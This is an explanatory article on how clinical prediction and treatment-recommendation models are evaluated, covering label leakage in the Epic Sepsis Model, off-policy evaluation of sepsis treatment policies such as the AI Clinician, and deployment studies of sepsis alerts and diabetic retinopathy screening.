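A prediction is useful to a clinician only if it comes before the clinician has reached the same conclusion. A model tested on old records can easily end up using information that exists only because someone already suspected the disease. An order for a blood culture, for example, often means that a doctor suspects an infection. A model with access to that order can score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, a problem researchers call label leakage.

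The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published an independent test with disappointing results. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo et al., 2025) puts the AUROC in that study at about 0.63. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) cites a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% from earlier testing on hospital inpatients.

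Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from predictions that were too late to matter. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and changed only which predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
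|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians also ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The related orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Before the first order, the model did no better than guessing.

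Leakage may not explain the whole fall, for two reasons. Earlier predictions use less data, so they should be harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though by less than the Epic model's. The strictest test may also be too strict, because a doctor who orders a lactate test hasn't necessarily decided to treat, and an alert at that point could still speed up treatment. But when Kamran and colleagues counted predictions up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was still only 0.55.

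Epic released a second version in 2022 that does much better on this kind of test. Wong and colleagues studied it at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. The range fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC did not fall when they removed predictions made after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed those made after the first lactate order. The second version seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions than the first did, though the improvement may vary by hospital.

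### Measurements that nobody took

Hospitals don't measure everything in every patient, and the gaps follow a pattern. A patient may have no lactate result because the doctor thought the patient looked well. Researchers who fill the gap with a normal value teach the model to treat unmeasured patients as healthy. If they instead tell the model that the value is missing, it can learn the doctors' ordering habits. Either method may work well in the original hospital and then fail in one that measures lactate in everyone. Aziz and colleagues warn that a model may in this way detect the care surrounding a suspected disease instead of the disease's early signs.

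Old records can also make data look more complete than they were at the time. A laboratory result may be recorded under the time a nurse drew the blood, although the doctor didn't see the result until an hour later. If researchers use the earlier time, they give the model information it wouldn't have in live use.

Missing data can also remove patients from the test. The second Epic model gives unreliable scores in the first hour of care if the patient has no complete blood count, a routine test. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored those scores, which meant excluding patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the model works when it has the data it needs, but the reported sensitivity is too high as an estimate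 of the share of a hospital's sepsis patients who will get a useful warning.

### Turning many predictions into one score

The second Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets hundreds. Researchers usually reduce these to one number per patient, often the highest. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used this method on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else they took the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

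However, nobody on the ward knows when those eight hours start. The method also leaves out false alarms from earlier in the stay for patients who later developed sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They then simulated the common hospital practice of silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first, which meant that an early false alarm could silence a later correct alert. The AUROC fell to 0.53.

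Dutta and colleagues found a smaller drop, from an AUROC of 0.89 per visit to 0.84 for individual predictions over the next eight hours. Their hospitals had trained the model on local patients, while Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results, which ignores any accuracy the model gains from the fact that most sepsis appears soon after arrival. Their figure of 0.62 may therefore understate the model's overall accuracy, but it is still a better guide than 0.86 to whether an alert on the third day of a stay is informative.

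### Other hospitals and later years

Even if researchers avoid all these problems, accuracy can change when a model moves to another hospital or stays in use for years, because patients, equipment, treatments and record-keeping differ from place to place and change over time. Machine-learning researchers call these differences dataset shift.

The drop in performance on new patients is often moderate. Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues (2026), in *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, describe a model that diagnoses ovarian cancer from routine laboratory tests. Its AUROC was 0.949 on patients from the original setting and about 0.88 at each of two other hospitals. Aziz and colleagues report that the AUROC of a model that detects liver scarring fell from 0.816 to 0.746 and 0.793, although the datasets defined the disease differently, which may explain part of the fall. Models like these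 could still be useful, but a hospital that planned its staffing around the original figure would probably find that the model performed worse than expected.

Models don't always become less accurate over time. The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes models that researchers trained on emergency visits from 2016 to early 2020 and tested on visits from 2021 and 2022. The AUROC was above 0.92 despite the pandemic in between.

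The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had each adjusted the second Epic model to their own past patients, but the results still varied widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses. The system with the highest AUROC, MetroHealth in Cleveland, didn't have the most trustworthy alerts. Its AUROC was 0.92 and its positive predictive value 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC of only 0.85 but a positive predictive value of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

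### What external validation can and can't fix

Good external validation addresses many of these problems. If researchers include every eligible patient in order of arrival, the prevalence will be realistic. If they fix the prediction times in advance and use only data that had reached the chart by then, they remove much of the leakage. Testing at several hospitals shows how much accuracy varies. Independent tests exposed weaknesses in the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, and Wong and colleagues found that the second version outperformed it at all four health systems. Hospitals have been slow to respond, though. According to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

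External validation doesn't reveal a mistake that the new study repeats. Three of the later studies of the Hypotension Prediction Index used new patients but chose their data the same way the original developers did, and got similarly impressive results. Likewise, testing the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined at 50 more hospitals would have confirmed that it predicted spending. To find such errors, someone has to compare the label with a better measure of what matters, for example by having doctors review a sample of charts.

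Tests on recent data are also harder to interpret if the model is already in use. Wong and colleagues collected their data while clinicians were receiving the alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, and so make the patient more likely to be recorded as having it. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new version, which makes a large effect unlikely. But all four systems had already been using the old version's alerts, so this comparison can't show how either version affected the labels.

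Because results vary so much, Wong and colleagues advise each health system to test the model on its own patients. This is good advice for a large system, but small hospitals may not have enough cases. Dutta and colleagues included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, in their study. The two hospitals had a total of 11,215 visits in five and a half months, and only 19 met the quality-reporting definition of sepsis.

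## How a treatment policy is scored from old records

A retrospective test of a sepsis alert compares each prediction with what happened to the patient. If the model predicted sepsis on Tuesday, the chart shows whether the patient had it by Wednesday. Researchers can't check a treatment recommendation this way. Suppose a system would have given more fluid to a patient who received little and died. The chart can't show whether the extra fluid would have saved her. A larger archive doesn't solve the problem, because it still records only one course of treatment for each patient.

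*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes asking "what will happen" from asking "what should be done". To answer the second question from old records, researchers have to estimate outcomes that never occurred. The death rate that Xu and colleagues reported for *medDreamer*'s ventilator policy is such an estimate.

### States, actions and rewards

Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explain the standard vocabulary. A state, s, is a summary of the patient's condition at one moment, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. An action, a, is a treatment choice. A reward, r, is a number that scores what follows, and a patient's return, G, is the sum of the rewards over the whole stay. (Researchers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1, so that they count a little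 less.)

A policy gives the probability of choosing each action a in each state s, written b(a|s) for the clinicians' policy and π(a|s) for the new policy. The value of a policy is the average return of patients treated under it. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of π from the records of patients whom clinicians treated under b. Researchers usually have to estimate b as well, because the records don't include how likely clinicians were to choose each action.

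Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, applied this to 19,275 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston archive. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions. The reward came only at the end and was positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

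How states are defined can change the policy a great deal. In one experiment, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and treated each group as a state. They then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices, although the data and the learning method were the same.

### Reweighting the patients

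The best-known method of off-policy evaluation is importance sampling, which relies on patients who happened to get the treatment that π would have recommended. Researchers give each patient a weight by multiplying one ratio for every time step t:

w = product over all t of π(aₜ|sₜ) ÷ b(aₜ|sₜ)

The weight is large if the patient's treatments are likely under π but clinicians rarely chose them. It is zero if π would never have chosen one of them. In weighted importance sampling, the estimated value of the policy is the weighted mean return, where the sums run over patients:

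V(π) ≈ Σ(w × G) ÷ Σw

The basic version divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. Its estimate is correct on average if b is known, but a few large weights can push the estimate far outside the possible range. Gottesman and colleagues used a scale from −100 to +100 and got unweighted estimates that were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The weighted version stays within the range but has some bias, which shrinks as the data grow.

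To find out how many patients an estimate really depends on, researchers calculate the effective sample size:

Effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

The effective sample size is 500 if 500 patients have equal weights, but close to 1 if one of them has nearly all the weight.

Suppose an archive covers 3,000 patients who each needed three treatment decisions. The new policy recommends a single action at each step, and clinicians chose that action 10% of the time. About one patient in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) therefore got the recommended treatment at every step. Those three patients have a weight of 1,000 each and the other 2,997 have a weight of zero, so the effective sample size is 3. If all three survived, the estimated survival rate is 100%, and if one died, it is 67%.

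Unequal weights make this worse. Suppose clinicians chose the recommended action only 2% of the time in the last state that one of the three patients reached. That patient's weight rises to 5,000, or five sevenths of the total, and the effective sample size falls to 1.8. The estimated survival rate is then at least 71% if that patient lived and at most 29% if that patient died, whatever happened to the other 2,999.

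Intensive care involves many more than three decisions, with 18 four-hour steps over 72 hours. If clinicians had an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, about one patient in 262,000 would match it throughout. Real matches are more common, but mostly because some patients need little treatment and leave quickly. In the test set that Gottesman and colleagues used, an average of only 25 of 3,855 patients had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

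Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that resemble what clinicians already do, and letting a policy offer several options instead of one. Both steps make the estimate more reliable but limit how far the policy can depart from current care, so the records are least informative about the policies that would change care the most.

### Confounding by indication

The weights correct for differences between the new policy and the clinicians' policy only if the state includes everything that affected both the clinicians' choices and the outcome. Doctors give sicker patients more treatment, and sicker patients die more often, so a helpful drug can look harmful. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. In this invented example, a drug lowers the risk of death in both severe and mild cases:

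| Cases | Treatment | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Drug | 900 | 270 (30%) |
| Severe | No drug | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | Drug | 100 | 4 (4%) |
| Mild | No drug | 900 | 45 (5%) |

Overall, 27% of the treated patients died, compared with 8.5% of the untreated patients. If the records show which cases were severe, importance sampling correctly estimates that 22.5% of patients would die under a policy of treating nobody, compared with the 18% who died under the clinicians' decisions.

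Now suppose that the doctors judged severity from the patient's color and breathing and never recorded it. All 2,000 patients then fall into one state, in which clinicians seem to give the drug half the time. The estimated death rate for treating nobody becomes 8.5%, less than half the clinicians' rate, although treating nobody would actually kill about 90 more of these patients. The effective sample size is 1,000, which is too large to alert a reader to the mistake.

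Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that the records contain every such factor. Researchers have to ask clinicians what they consider and then judge whether the records cover it.

Researchers can also create the problem by grouping patients too coarsely. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary clustering put patients with and without septic shock into the same states, although doctors had given the two groups different doses of vasopressors. They argue that this biases a policy toward too little treatment, because healthier patients get less treatment and still do better. They reduced the problem by choosing groups that more closely tracked treatments and outcomes.

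A learned policy can be most dangerous for the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients. Most of them had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records had hardly any examples of such patients going without treatment, so the learning method had no evidence that withholding it would be worse.

As a simpler check, some researchers plot death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. They take it as a good sign if deaths are lowest where the gap is zero. But Gottesman and colleagues got similar U-shaped curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses patients received, so the gap mostly reflected how much treatment each patient had received,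 and therefore how sick the patient was.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Importance sampling can leave most of an archive unused. Fitted Q-evaluation uses every recorded step by training a model to predict the return that follows from a given state and action. Researchers write this prediction as Q(s, a). The procedure has five steps:

1. Split each stay into time steps, each with a state, the clinicians' action, a reward and the next state.
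2. Train a model to predict the reward from the state and action. At the end of a stay, the reward reflects whether the patient survived.
3. Use the model to estimate what would follow from the next state if π chose the treatment there, and add this to the reward for the current step.
4. Retrain the model to predict these new totals, and repeat until the predictions settle. Each round carries information about the outcome one time step further back.
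5. Average the predictions for all patients' first states, with π choosing the actions.

In symbols, the total in the third step is r + γ × Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there.

With this method, a patient who got the recommended treatment on Monday but not on Tuesday still contributes to the estimate. But if clinicians rarely gave a treatment to patients in a given state, the model has to extrapolate from less similar patients. Confounding by indication also remains a problem, since the model learns from the same treatment choices.

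A more direct approach is to score a policy with the Q-values that produced it, but this tends to give too high a score. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value will often pick one whose estimate is too high by chance, and the same error then raises the policy's score. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) uses a comparison of this type as one measure of a sepsis policy's quality, along with how often the policy agreed with clinicians near the end of a stay.

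Doubly robust methods combine the two main approaches by starting from a model's predictions and using the weighted records to correct its errors. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used such a method to test a system in which a language model proposes doses and a second model chooses among them. Death scored −1 and survival +1. On 500 test patients from MIMIC-III, the policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. If we ignore the discount factor, this would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where 15 per 100 died.

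The effective sample size was 1.9, and Pei and colleagues capped 47% of the ratios between the two policies' probabilities to limit extreme weights. A narrow interval calculated from so few influential patients is not very reassuring. At a Beijing hospital, where they refitted parts of the system on local data, the estimated gain was 0.058 and the interval included zero.

Fitted Q-evaluation also favored the new policy, but this support is only partly independent because the doubly robust estimate uses the same predictions. The two methods gave a policy that chose treatments at random very different scores, −1.50 and +0.40, although no true value could be below −1. Even a model that Pei and colleagues trained only to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.5, so unusual recommendations aren't the only cause of small effective samples. Pei and colleagues state that their results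 are not estimates of changes in mortality and that clinical use would require prospective evaluation.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published in 2018 by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, describes the best-known system of this kind. They sorted the measurements of patients in MIMIC-III into 750 states and built 500 candidate models. They chose the model whose policy had the highest lower bound on its estimated value, then tested that policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units or hospitals in a Philips database.

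Weighted importance sampling gave the AI policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival. The policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressors. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. In a paper by Gottesman and colleagues, which Komorowski co-authored, the same check had favored even a policy of never treating anybody. Komorowski and colleagues said that the system would need prospective trials, but estimates of the possible benefit spread anyway. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the system's advice, cites a potential fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

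Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 models in the original results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians. They attributed this to the evaluation method, which gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors treated them differently from what the AI policy recommends. A policy that recommended different treatment in difficult cases could therefore have those cases left out of its score, while the clinicians' score still included every patient who died despite good care.

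Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed one patient for whom it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg. They also considered the original four-hour steps too long, because vasopressors act almost immediately. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can fall and then recover after a doctor gives the drug. The summary of that step can then look as if the doctor gave vasopressors to someone with normal blood pressure.

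Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug score was misleading because it came only from patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that their policy couldn't have benefited from this effect, since it recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. They agreed that four-hour intervals were coarse but defended rewarding survival instead of blood pressure, because improving short-term measurements can make long-term survival worse. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and called off-policy evaluation "a very difficult problem".

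They were right that a single patient, treated by a differently built model, proves little about the AI Clinician. But their explanation of the no-drug score supports the main criticism, that the method can rank a policy above the clinicians because of which patients count toward its score. A policy that uses more vasopressors matches a different set of patients, and the score alone can't show whether those patients were comparable to everyone else.

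Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. So the policy wasn't recommending treatments that almost nobody had tried in those states, but enough patients may still not have followed it for long. If clinicians chose the recommended action 5% of the time at every step, only one patient in 8,000 would follow the policy for three steps in a row.

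### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) examined whether fitted Q-evaluation could also produce a false improvement. The study used records of 44,894 patients with ischemic stroke, the type caused by a blocked blood vessel, from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six treatment options, mostly combinations of statins and drugs that prevent clots, once early in the hospital stay and once at discharge. The main outcome was disability three months later, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

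The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people, so Rhee ruled that method out and relied on fitted Q-evaluation. Across about 450 training runs, scores taken directly from the policies' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation. The gap shows how much a policy's score can depend on the method, though not how far either estimate was from the truth.

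With a standard reward, fitted Q-evaluation gave the policy a small advantage over the doctors. The advantage grew when Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse within 72 hours. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for results better than predicted:

| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
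| Standard three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Standard outcome plus penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month outcome adjusted for prognosis | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Outcome and penalty both adjusted for prognosis | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome adjusted for prognosis | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even the gain of +0.0101 was only about 6% of a point. But readers could easily conclude from a p-value of 0.0002 that the policy was better than the doctors. After the full adjustment, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

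For any fixed policy, subtracting the outcome predicted from the patient's condition before treatment shouldn't change the true gain over the clinicians, because it changes both scores by the same amount. If the estimated gain shrinks anyway, some of the original gain probably came from the model's failure to separate the effects of severity from those of treatment. Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding".

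Rhee also calculated an E-value, a common measure of how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away a result. For the gain of +0.0101 it was 18.37, which would normally be very reassuring. But an E-value concerns factors missing from the analysis, and the researchers had recorded how ill the patients were. The figure is also less reassuring because Rhee used an approximate, non-standard conversion to calculate it.

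The study is limited to one registry of large Korean referral hospitals that already followed guidelines closely, so there may have been little room for improvement. Nearly all the patient information was the same at both decision points, which makes the problem much simpler than treating sepsis hour by hour. The adjustment may have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's conservative estimate. The 95% interval for the fully adjusted gain runs from −0.002 to +0.007, which includes zero.

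In the three-month comparison, the adjusted reward also left out the standard reward's extra penalty for death and bonus for near-complete recovery. A policy trained on a different reward may also recommend different treatments, so the fall in the estimated gain isn't purely a correction to one policy's score. The extra reward changes are less of a problem in the one-year comparison, where the main change was to replace the average outcome with each patient's predicted outcome. The gain disappeared there too. In a separate analysis of 32,583 patients that didn't use reinforcement learning, Rhee found no significant reduction in recurrent strokes for any of the treatments compared.

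### When records and trials agree

Researchers can sometimes learn the effects of treatment from old records by asking narrower questions. In trial emulation, they first write the protocol of a randomised trial they would like to run. The protocol specifies who could join, which treatments to compare, when follow-up would begin and which outcomes to count. They then find patients in the records who fit the protocol, adjust for differences between the treatment groups and compare the results.

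To test how well this works, Shirley Wang and colleagues in the RCT-DUPLICATE project used US insurance claims to emulate 32 randomised drug trials. In their results, published in 2023, the correlation between the effects in the trials and in the emulations was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design they could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. They hadn't planned this split in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but it suggests that emulations match trials much more closely when the data allow researchers to copy the trial's design.

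The successes came from favorable conditions. Many of the trials compared drugs for long-term illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. In these comparisons, follow-up can begin with the first prescription, many patients take each drug, and claims record major outcomes such as heart attacks fairly well. Confounding by indication is also less severe when doctors prescribe either drug to similar patients than when treated patients are compared with untreated ones. The researchers chose trials they thought they could emulate, so the results don't show how well the approach would work for medical questions in general.

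Sepsis treatment meets some of these conditions. Hospitals reliably record in-hospital deaths, admission to intensive care provides a clear starting point, and the archives contain blood pressures and laboratory results that insurance claims usually lack. But doctors repeatedly adjust doses in response to the patient's condition, which depends partly on earlier doses, so researchers have to account for severity at every step. They are also often comparing more treatment with less, which is where confounding by indication is strongest. And if almost nobody followed a new policy from start to finish, the records contain too few patients to serve as its treatment arm.

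An emulation would be more promising for a single decision, such as whether to start vasopressors or give another liter of fluid first when a patient's blood pressure has just dropped below 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues list the timing of vasopressors among the unresolved questions in sepsis care, and doctors who disagree about it may treat similar patients differently. Researchers would still need to know why each doctor chose to wait or act. Even a correct answer would apply only to that decision, not to a policy that chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours.

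## What happens between a model's output and a patient's outcome

Researchers could know exactly how accurate a model is for today's patients and still not know whether using it will help anyone, because an output does nothing by itself. The software has to produce it from whatever data are available at that moment. Someone who can act on it has to see it in time, trust it enough to reassess the patient, and do something different as a result. The new treatment then has to work better than the care the patient would otherwise have had. A test on old records measures how often the output is right, which is only the first part of this process.

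### Following the sepsis alert to the bedside

The hypothetical sepsis alert described earlier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A hospital runs it on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have sepsis. Without the alert, 100 of those 500 patients (20%) would die.

| Step | Share of the previous row | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Have sepsis | | 500 |
| The alert flags them | 80% | 400 |
| Clinicians had not already recognized the sepsis | 50% | 200 |
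| Clinicians act on the alert | 60% | 120 |
| Would die without earlier treatment | 20% | 24 |
| Survive because of earlier treatment | 15% | 3.6 |

The alert averts about 3.6 deaths, so sepsis mortality falls from 20% to about 19.3%. It also goes off for 950 patients who don't have sepsis. In total, staff deal with 1,350 alerts, or 375 for every death averted.

The calculation is a simple product:

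Deaths averted = patients with sepsis × sensitivity × share not yet recognized × share acted on × risk of death × share of deaths that earlier treatment prevents

The usual retrospective test supplies the sensitivity. Researchers can get some of the other numbers from records, such as how often doctors had ordered antibiotics before the alert would have gone off. But they can't learn from records how often clinicians would have acted on an alert none of them saw.

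Raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% would increase the number of deaths averted from 3.6 to 4.5. If sensitivity stayed at 80% but clinicians acted on every correct alert, the number would rise to 6. A hospital with this alert might therefore gain more from improving how staff respond than from buying a more accurate model.

The steps also affect each other. Staff who get many useless alerts respond less to all alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that alert fatigue may undermine the safety benefits of AI systems. Suppose the hospital lowers the alert's threshold so that it catches 90% of sepsis cases, and the extra false alarms reduce the share of alerts that clinicians act on from 60% to 50%. The alert would then avert about 3.4 deaths instead of 3.6, even though it would detect 50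 more cases.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation favors the model in some ways. It assumes that patients whose sepsis the doctors had missed are as likely to die as the others, and it leaves out any harm from false alerts to the 950 patients who had them. Even so, it shows that a model can detect four fifths of sepsis cases but change the outcome for fewer than one in a hundred patients with sepsis.

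### The model as part of an intervention

If the benefit depends on all these steps, evaluating the model alone makes little sense. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should evaluate the "intervention ensemble", the model together with the knowledge, practices and procedures that people need to use it well. The philosopher Alex John London, a co-author, had earlier helped to develop the idea for drug research.

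A drug can cure, do nothing or kill, depending on the dose, the schedule and the patient. Researchers use early trials to look for the limits within which it is useful, and later trials to test whether patients benefit when doctors use it within those limits. McCradden and colleagues want clinical AI to be tested in the same way. They say developers should specify six things: the use case, the task and how the model's output enters into decisions, the level of performance that counts as success, performance in different groups of patients, the conditions and limits of use, and a plan for monitoring.

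IDx-DR is an FDA-approved system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In a trial at 10 primary care sites, staff with four hours of training used it with a standard camera, and it detected more-than-mild disease with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. This is good evidence about diagnosis, collected prospectively and in the intended setting. But the trial didn't test whether patients reached a specialist sooner or lost less of their sight. Someone with a positive result still has to get an appointment, go to it and receive treatment that works.

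McCradden and colleagues also cite Madeleine Clare Elish's research on the sepsis system Sepsis Watch. Elish found that its success depended heavily on nurses whose job was to get care teams to respond to the outputs. A hospital that installed the same software without those nurses would be using a different intervention, even if the model's AUROC were identical.

If every change in staffing makes a new intervention, no study of one hospital applies to another, and nobody can afford a trial in each. The drug analogy is less helpful here because a manufacturer can specify a dose but can't supply a hospital's staff. The sensible response is to find out which parts of the intervention matter and describe them well enough for others to copy. McCradden and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated whether their framework improves how people use AI.

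Clinicians need to know when a system works well, when it doesn't, and how it compares with the alternatives, but they don't need to understand how it reaches its conclusions. Doctors already use many treatments whose mechanism is unknown, relying on evidence from well-designed trials.

### Eye screening in Thailand

A Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy ran into trouble before anyone had a result to assess. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients, according to a 2020 *MIT Technology Review* article, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to 10 weeks. Google's model was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

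Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had designed it to reject low-quality images to protect its accuracy. Patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. The software also ran on remote servers, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

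A retrospective test on good photographs would have missed all of this. Its accuracy figure would cover only the images the software could read, and would leave out the patients who made a second journey because their images were unreadable. Some of the problems were easy to fix once the researchers saw them. Beede writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. Beede also reports that nurses could identify a positive result with confidence and refer the patient sooner.

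Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the model on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. It detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. The researchers still conclude that anyone introducing such a system has to take workflows and local conditions into account.

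### Advice on complex sepsis cases

Recommendations give clinicians more room to disagree than a yes-or-no screening result does. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested one sepsis system first on old records and then with physicians, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of evidence.

Their system, built on MIMIC-IV, finds 100 past cases that resemble the current patient. It groups them by which of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment they received, and recommends the one with the lowest death rate. (Confounding by indication is a risk here too.)

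The researchers scored the system by weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients it had not been trained on. Survival was worth 15 points and death −15, with small adjustments for changes in severity along the way. They then repeated the comparison for four overlapping groups of complex cases:

| Patients | System's estimated advantage over clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
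| Severe organ dysfunction | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |
| Widely differing plausible treatments | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |

Readers who saw only the top row would conclude that the system beats doctors. The intervals for the complex groups all include zero, so the results don't establish that the system was worse than doctors in any of them. But its advantage was significantly smaller for patients with widely differing treatment options than for other patients, and the same was true of patients with many abnormal results. Doctors are most likely to want advice about these patients, since guidelines already cover the simpler cases.

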